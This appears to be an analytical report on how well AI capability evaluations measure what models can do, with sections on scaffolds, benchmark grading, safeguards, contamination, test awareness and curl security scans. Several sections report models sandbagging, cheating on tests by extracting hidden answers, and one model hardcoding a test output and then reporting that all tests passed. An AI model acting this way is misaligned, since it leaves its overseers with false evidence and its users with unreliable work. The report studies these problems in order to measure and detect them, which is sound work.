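These duties are compatible if different people hold them. The evaluator can report a measurement with its conditions, and whoever decides on the release can add an allowance for the period of use. It is a mistake to treat the measurement as if it already included that allowance. Many criticisms of past tests don't require evaluators to have forecast later methods. Turtayev and colleagues call for stronger evaluations of risky capabilities, and Glazunov and Brand warn that poor test methods could hide a breakthrough. Both base their arguments mainly on methods that already existed.

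Further training is an existing method that can reduce the need to guess. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked on the type of model that was hardest to unlock. The experiment shows that a team can try many prompts and still miss something that a little training would bring out. It provides little evidence about how often testers miss abilities in ordinary models, which don't have a hidden password.

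### Is there less left to find?

The right allowance depends on how much untapped ability models have. Some AI safety researchers argue that this amount has stayed level or fallen since GPT-4. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, often ones that a computer can check. This training brings out much of the ability that used to require clever prompts, and reasoning models now think in steps without being asked. A new prompt should therefore add little on tasks like those in training when the amount of computation is similar.

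The argument allows for exceptions. Models may have more untapped ability on messy tasks where success is hard to check. A cautious evaluator could assume that a model might eventually do as well on these tasks as on comparable tasks it was trained on. Using far more computation per answer could also help, perhaps as much as waiting 6 to 12 months for a better model, but it would often be impractically expensive.

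Critics reply that failing to name an untapped ability is weak evidence that none exists. Few people in 2020, for example, could have named step-by-step prompting. Critics also argue that companies put more effort into building the next model than into exploring the last one, and that today's elicitation methods may gradually stop working on more advanced systems without anyone noticing.

The first argument is fairly convincing for ordinary programming and mathematics, where a single phrase in the prompt is unlikely to improve a reasoning model's results as much as it improved GPT-3's. Extra computation still helps there, as Epoch AI showed with repeated and often more expensive runs on Erdős problems. The argument is weakest for the abilities that matter most to release decisions, such as helping to make biological weapons. Developers have little reason to train a model to do this, and they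 train it to refuse. Even people who think untapped ability has stopped growing accept that determined elicitation might get considerably more out of a model in that area.

### Margins for later improvement

Developers' safety frameworks have allowed for later methods partly by repeating tests. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated, and for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next round. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every three months of such progress, with warning levels set below the dangerous ones. The European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin that accounts for both under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment.

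Naptime appeared two months after the scores it overturned, so a developer testing at either interval could have relied on an outdated result for a while. A margin protects against improvements between tests, but its size is hard to choose. With one attempt per program, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 69 points on buffer overflows and by 4 on the harder memory flaws. A 20-point margin would have been far too small for the first and five times as large as needed for the second.

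## Do gains found after release carry over to other tasks?

A developer might set its safety margin by adding the gain from a new scaffold on one benchmark to the score on another. This works only if gains carry over between tasks and models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a useful test because two groups ran it with the same tool, Claude Code. One group found a very large gain, and the other found none.

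### A gain of 36 points on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data, and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The 45 tasks come from computer science, social science and medicine. The benchmark is part of a larger project, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), to compare many models under standard conditions. The team therefore tested Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had already used for other models. Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks, or 42%.

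The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, and it solved 35 tasks, or 78%. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Claude Code run cost $87, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent, so extra spending doesn't explain the gain.

Carlini also found grading errors, which the team described in its announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. To allow for small variations, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. The grader also rejected reasonable interpretations of some ambiguous questions. The team marked eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand and removed one because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose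 to 42 out of 44, or 95%.

The rise from 42% to 78% is an elicitation gain, but the rise from 78% to 95% came from grading the same answers differently. Crediting Claude Code with the full rise from 42% to 95% means comparing its corrected score with CORE-Agent's uncorrected one. If CORE-Agent had also answered all eight regraded tasks correctly, its corrected score could have been as high as 61%.

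Both problems made Opus 4.5 look less capable than it was, but better elicitation would have fixed only the first. The team says the grading errors were much harder to notice when it built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20% at the time. Few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Other errors made scores too high. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file without running the code. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. On this version, Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks (90%) with Claude Code and 32 (82%) with CORE-Agent.

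The gap shrank from 36 points to 8, and the remaining gap, equal to three tasks, could easily be chance. The changed tasks, corrected grading and different reasoning settings may all have contributed to the shrinkage. The original gain did not fully carry over even to a revised version of the same benchmark.

### One tool, two models

The original leaderboard also has scores for an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, with both scaffolds:

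| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of switching to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% (23 of 45) | 42% (19 of 45) | −9 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% (19 of 45) | 78% (35 of 45) | +36 points |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the scaffold) depends on another (the model). The average effect of Claude Code is about +13 points, far from its effect on either model. The scaffold also determines which model looks better. The newer model scores 9 points lower than the older one with CORE-Agent and 36 points higher with Claude Code.

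Each score comes from a single run, so the standard error of each effect is about 10 points. The 9-point drop for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance. With CORE-Agent at a higher reasoning setting, Opus 4.1 scored only 42%, and compared with that score, Claude Code made no difference. The gap between the two models' effects is much less likely to be chance, because it is about 44 points, roughly three times its standard error. Claude Code probably helped Opus 4.5 much more than Opus 4.1, even if it didn't hurt Opus 4.1.

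Two smaller Claude models were in between. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%.

The CORE-Bench team was unsure why the effects differed so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Later results on the revised benchmark don't fit either idea very well. With CORE-Agent, the newer Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, the best score in the study, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 20, the worst. Opus 4.6 solved 36 with Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 solved 37 with Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent.

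In the logs, GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex. This usually worked if the paper's code had run properly. But agents also did it after abandoning the original code, and then they were right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to these failures, so Codex's advantage should largely disappear on tasks that don't involve reading figures.

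A model can get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Some of these differences would probably also occur between two runs of the same scaffold.

### No detectable gain on METR's tasks

METR tests models on software tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

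METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, Triframe and a simple version of ReAct. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the best. Sceptics suspected that models performed worse in these scaffolds than in Claude Code or Codex, which the models' developers had worked hard to optimise. To test this, a METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

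Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is a new task list, made by drawing tasks at random from the original list and putting each one back before the next draw, until the new list is as long as the original. Some tasks appear more than once, and usually more than a third don't appear at all. A computer recalculates both scaffolds' results on each new list. Over thousands of samples, the share that each scaffold wins shows how much the ranking depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used 5,000 such samples in another comparison of scaffolds, and kept all attempts at the same question together.

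A share of 50.7% means that the data give no indication of which scaffold is better, not that Claude Code won on half the tasks. The 14.5% leans towards Triframe, but it would have to be below 2.5% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The test could have missed a moderate effect. In a separate evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks is more precise, since a hard task lowers both results, but it could still easily miss a tool that lengthened the time horizon by a quarter.

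One concern was that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run with either scaffold, and the model's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit. The researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not report a similar check for GPT-5, which had a budget of 16 million tokens.

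Other limitations could have lowered the newer tools' scores. METR's software for running them was somewhat rough, and GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for programming, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. Both tools are also designed for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. But the researcher looked for technical faults in runs where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's scaffolds, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. The new tools still did not come out ahead, even though this check favoured them. METR's earlier trials with other models had found no major improvement either.

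The two studies of Opus 4.5 don't contradict each other, because a gain always depends on what the new tool replaces:

gain = score with the new scaffold − score with the old scaffold

The CORE-Bench team compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had used for many models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, which had done better than Triframe for Opus 4.5 in preliminary measurements. If ReAct suits Opus 4.5 much better than CORE-Agent does, Claude Code could be equally good in both studies and still show a large gain in only one. The tasks and the measure of success also differed. Running ReAct on CORE-Bench and CORE-Agent on METR's tasks would help show how much each difference matters.

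### Extra features on OEIS Open

A third study, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), found no benefit from additional features. It tested models on open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. As in FrontierMath Erdős, a model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

The basic agent was a ReAct loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed the remaining budget. One variant, DeepAgent, could also delegate work to other copies of the model, store notes in a persistent memory and keep a to-do list. Another added an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers to the basic agent. Adamczewski ran all three versions with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 for each attempt.

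Gemini solved 28% or 29% with every version, and the other two models solved between 36% and 41%. The standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as Claude Code's on CORE-Bench would have been obvious. Larger budgets did help, raising the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

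The library might be more useful on other problems. For 47% of the full set of 492 conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so there may have been little relevant work to find. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the result in their FrontierMath Erdős paper but kept both DeepAgent and the library for that benchmark because future models may make better use of them.

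The basic agent also did better than AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system that evolves a population of partial proofs. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of $50 per conjecture, the basic agent solved 147 of the 492, while AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 at a similar cost per solution. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because AlphaProof Nexus used an older model.

### How widely the effects vary

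Larger comparisons also find that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model and the tasks. Starace tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points on the harder questions and 3 on the easier ones. These figures leave out attempts that failed because of a software fault, and if those count as wrong answers, the gaps are 14 and 13 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points on the harder questions and 4 on the easier ones.

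On the harder questions, scaffolds that planned ahead helped Opus 4.7 more than the two smaller Claude models. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before collecting the data, that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so planning may not account for the whole difference.

Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller effects on success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance. However, the least efficient scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient. An evaluator with a fixed token budget might therefore find a large difference between scaffolds that do about equally well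 when the budget is generous.

The gap between the best and worst scaffold also tends to exaggerate small effects. If chance moves each score independently by about 5 points, the highest and lowest scores of three equally good scaffolds will differ by about 8 points on average.

A change of scaffold can even move different models' scores in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the results lowered Opus 4.6's score on a sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the test measures behaviour rather than ability, but using a single correction for the scaffold raises the same problem on ability tests.

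*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how stable model rankings are when the scaffold changes, on a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models identically. Its estimates for nine benchmarks ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. CORE-Bench Hard, where Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 swapped places, therefore had the most stable rankings of the nine. The swap is a poor guide to how often scaffolds change rankings on that benchmark, and rankings on some other benchmarks are much less stable.

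### Applying one gain to another test

Suppose an evaluator reads about the CORE-Bench result and wants to correct an old score of 10% on a different test. Even if the gain carried over perfectly, the evaluator would have to decide what exactly had carried over:

| What stays the same as on CORE-Bench | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| The gain in percentage points (+36) | 46% |
| The ratio of the new score to the old (1.84) | 18% |
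| The share of failures that become successes (62%) | 65% |

The CORE-Bench data can't show which of these methods is right, and their answers range from 18% to 65%. If the old score had been 60%, the second method would give an impossible 111%.

The evaluator would also have to assume that the old scaffold on the other test was as poorly suited to its model as CORE-Agent was to Opus 4.5. If the scaffold was already good, there would be no such error to correct. People are also more likely to hear about a gain of 36 points than a gain of zero, so the best-known gains are probably larger than typical ones.

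A large gain is still a good reason to test again, especially if the earlier evaluators used a similar scaffold with the same model. They can run the new scaffold on the original tasks, or on a random sample if there are too many, and measure the gain directly. This is often affordable. Carlini's run of Opus 4.5 on all 45 CORE-Bench tasks cost less than $100.

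## Were testers and users working under the same conditions?

Rerunning an old test with a new scaffold removes one difference between testers and users, but others can remain even when both have the same model and tools. The testers may have used a version of it that doesn't refuse, the model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may act differently when it recognises a test. Some of these differences make test scores too low and others make them too high.

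### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers, separate systems that detect and block such requests. A refusal usually counts as a failure, even though it doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the normal version refused. The helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of running a campaign alone.

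Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its restricted configuration, Fable 5, gives hacking results only for Mythos 5, with its safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8, which takes over Fable 5's sensitive requests, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. On another hacking test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

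The 88.4% is therefore about ten times too high as a forecast for Fable 5. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, which appears to be hard. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two methods that each worked on a single task and none that worked generally. However, the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API, and the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer individual questions about hacking.

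Outside testers had access only to the restricted version. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 could raise the score only by answering questions that Fable 5 had refused.

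The higher score includes another model's answers and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers, so neither measures what the underlying model can do. The lower score is still accurate for a customer who uses the API without turning on the fallback. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same result (75.14% and 74.92%) because few of the tasks were on restricted subjects.

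### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training can score well by recalling them. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured it in four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

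Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and even copied a typing error from one of them. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
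| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the 16.6 points don't directly measure how much contamination raised its score. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to under 4%, though it could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. On the other hand, the method misses any question that a model has memorized only in part.

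The same researchers made a more direct comparison by running two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may simply have been harder. Testing a model trained before the original tasks came out would show how much of the drop is due to any extra difficulty.

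Contamination can also make a model worse at new work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. A user whose task differed slightly from the benchmark's would get a worse result because the model had seen the test.

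Users' successes can also come from recall, especially on published puzzles. A fixed model snapshot can't have memorised anything published after its training ended, but it may be able to look up the answer if a user gives it internet access.

### Recognising a test

Researchers may find that a test is recognisable, that a model's reasoning mentions being tested, or that recognising the test changes the model's result. These are separate findings, and only a changed result biases an estimate of capability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a study of six open-weight models.

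OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) measured several kinds of awareness in GPT-5.2 by comparing about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations with transcripts from conventional tests. GPT-5.2 produced the answers in both sets. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Another copy looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader would judge the answer, and a monitor rated from 0 to 100 how much this reasoning affected the model's decisions.

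| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight | Average rated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% | 9.5 |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.5% | 17% | 6.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.9% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% | 50.5 |
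| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 76% | 72.7 |

The detector classified nearly every test transcript as a test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

A test can be recognisable without changing the result. The detector identified almost every AIME transcript as a test, but the model reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of them, with almost no apparent effect. The rates for programming were much higher, so the model's concern with grading may have affected its work there, but the ratings don't show whether this raised or lowered its scores.

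In the four capability tests (programming, mathematics and question answering), the model never explicitly stated that it was in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of conduct rather than ability. It did so in 26.8% of the scheming transcripts. Williams and colleagues had expected no such statements in the capability tests, since these weren't alignment evaluations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that what a model states is only a lower bound on what it recognises.

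Li and colleagues found weaker recognition of tests than OpenAI did. They asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use and measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratings also depended on which model had written the real conversations, and every judge found Claude's more natural. OpenAI avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2's answers throughout, but its figures apply only to that model and those tests.

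To find out whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes a result, researchers have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment of this kind by Knecht and colleagues. They added or removed statements about being in a test in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the models' answers changed little if at all.

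Test awareness can have larger effects on a model's conduct. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour became more common when reasoning about being tested was suppressed and rarer when it was added. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals of test awareness in Mythos 5, the model complied more often with requests it would otherwise have refused or answered cautiously. These results concern what a model is willing to do, so they bear on capability only if a test's score depends on willingness, as it can when the task is dangerous.

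Even then, the bias can go in either direction. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 gave the task's resemblance to an automated evaluation as part of its reason for helping. A user who made the same request in a less test-like way might have got less help.

As a remedy, OpenAI proposes replaying the openings of real conversations with a new model before its release. The detector classified only 5.12% of these replays as tests, about the same as for real use. The method is designed to forecast how often a model will misbehave, and some of its forecasts had large errors. Ordinary conversations also rarely require a model's best performance.

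### Deliberate underperformance

A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid new restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. The test result would then be too low, and users could later discover the hidden ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Marks, Cundy and Bloom (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models from their answers, internal workings and response to further training, but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task reliably restored the hidden ability, while prompting did not.

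This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That is a problem for an auditor trying to find out whether a model sandbagged, but much less of a problem for an evaluator measuring its abilities, because the first score was too low either way and training helped correct it.

A multiple-choice test can sometimes reveal sandbagging by itself. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A model that gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this method to detect people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a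 model that always picks option B will score about 25%, the same as by guessing.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another model check 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher read the nine it rated most suspicious. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to try properly. In two, it reasoned that it should not try too hard to help a user evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders. In the last, the model only decided against gaming a benchmark, which was harmless. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final model and thought the helpful-only version's reluctance had probably not affected the results much.

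That is some evidence against frequent, obvious sandbagging. It is weaker evidence against a model that hides its intention, since the auditors in Marks and colleagues' experiment also had transcripts and still failed. But a model would need to hold back only during tests, and models recognize tests imperfectly. If GPT-5.2 held back whenever it classified a conversation as a test, it would also hold back in about 1 in 20 real conversations, and users might notice.

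### Passing without doing the task

Some models get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR (2026) found so much of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests.

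The detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

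Each method of scoring cheating makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those tasks are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have solved all 20 of those tasks or none, so its real ability could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If some cheating went undetected, the lower bound would be below 50%.

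The time horizon varied far more than the success rate does in this example. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Few tasks are long enough to distinguish a horizon of 11 hours from one of 270, so the result depends heavily on a small number of runs. When METR excluded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

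METR concluded that none of the three figures robustly measured the model's capabilities. It still judged, from the long-term trend in AI and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

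Users can mistake this kind of cheating for success. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs. In one, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test, then reported that all tests had passed. A user who relied on that report would have counted the run as a success. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models, so ordinary work should produce less cheating.

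### The direction of each difference

The table compares a test result with what users could achieve with the same weights and tools.

| Difference | Likely effect on the test result | Is the direction certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers use a version without safeguards, and users face them | Too high for ordinary users | Yes, on restricted subjects; for an attacker who gets past the safeguards, it may be about right |
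| Testers count refusals as failures | Too low as a measure of ability | Yes, if the model could have done some of the refused tasks |
| The model saw the test questions in training | Too high for new tasks | Almost; the size is hard to measure |
| The model recognises the test and acts differently | Unknown | No; it may help more or less than it would in real use |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Yes, but nobody knows how often it happens |
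| Testers count cheating as success | Too high | Yes, unless the model could have done the same tasks honestly |
| Testers count cheating as failure | Too low if the model could have succeeded honestly | No; undetected cheating raises the score |

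## What does the record of disappointing results show?

Users also find that models do less than developers led them to expect. A single failure proves less than a single success, because it refutes only the claim that the model always succeeds. Disappointing results show that an estimate was too high only if they establish that the model succeeds less often than the estimate implied, under the conditions the estimate assumed.

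### One confirmed flaw in curl

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first. It also offered access to open-source projects, including curl, a program and library that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, never got direct access, but someone with access used Mythos to scan curl's code, and curl's team received the results on 6 May.

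Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms among them.

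Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more or subtler problems than earlier AI tools, and concluded that the hype around it had been "primarily marketing". But in the same post, Stenberg wrote that AI tools were far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and that projects that had never used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with them.

The comparison with earlier tools put Mythos at a disadvantage, as Stenberg partly acknowledged. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were gone. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. One tool finds 70, and a better tool would have found those 70 and 15 more. If programmers fix the 70 before running the better tool, it finds only 15. Stenberg also noted that curl was just one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

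Many people responded to the result by pointing out that curl is among the most heavily checked code in the world. Stenberg (2026) answered in *curl up 2026 summary* that this was perhaps true, but that curl still had security problems. In late May, with about half the release cycle to go, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, a record for the project.

### What other searches of curl found

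| Date in 2026 | Scan or release | Vulnerabilities that curl's team confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos scan, with 5 claimed | 1 (low) |
| June | Release 8.21.0 | 18 (4 medium, 14 low) |
| Early September | Release 8.22.0 | 9 |
| 14 October | Release 8.23.0 | 22 (including 1 high) |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, with 45 claimed | 5 (low) |

One of the flaws fixed in June had been in curl since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE, which sells an AI security tool, claims credit for six of the 18 flaws fixed that month. The number of fixes in each release also depends on how many reports the team is willing to read. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts from that period that the overworked maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which may be one reason the September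 release had only nine fixes.

The Mythos scan had missed some of these flaws. Its summary included the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", but version 8.20.0, the latest release at the time, contained at least two. The curl project's notices for them, *CVE-2026-10536* and *CVE-2026-18924*, describe cases in which the library keeps using memory after freeing it. Both flaws are low severity and affect only applications that use uncommon HTTP/2 features.

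Heavy checking therefore explains only part of Mythos's short list, because there was still plenty to find. But one scan is a weak test of what Mythos could have found. According to the scan's notes on its method, copies of the model read files in parallel, then verified each suspected flaw by rereading the source code. The curl project says the first of the two memory errors makes a debug version of the library stop with an error, so a scan that also ran test programs might have caught it. Stenberg expected researchers to get more out of existing models with different prompts. The scan may have under-elicited Mythos, like the tests that users' successes are supposed to refute.

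In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg analyses the first results, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, classified 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

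Whether this is a poor result depends on what counts as a success. Between the May and November scans with Anthropic's tools, the share of claims that were vulnerabilities fell from 20% to 11%, while the share that identified a real problem rose from 40% to 91%. The May scan produced only five claims, too few for a precise comparison. The team had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the November claims faced a stricter test. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

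The November findings were so minor that Stenberg considered leaving the programme. Yet in September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to find the most serious curl flaw in years. A malicious server could exploit it to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. curl's team thought the flaw would be extremely difficult to exploit in practice, but still rated it high, making it only the third flaw to get that rating since 2021. Someone who saw only the November results would underrate the scanner, and would probably overrate it after seeing only the September flaw. Neither result can be credited to Mythos, because Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed which model the scanner uses.

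### Programmers who were slower with AI

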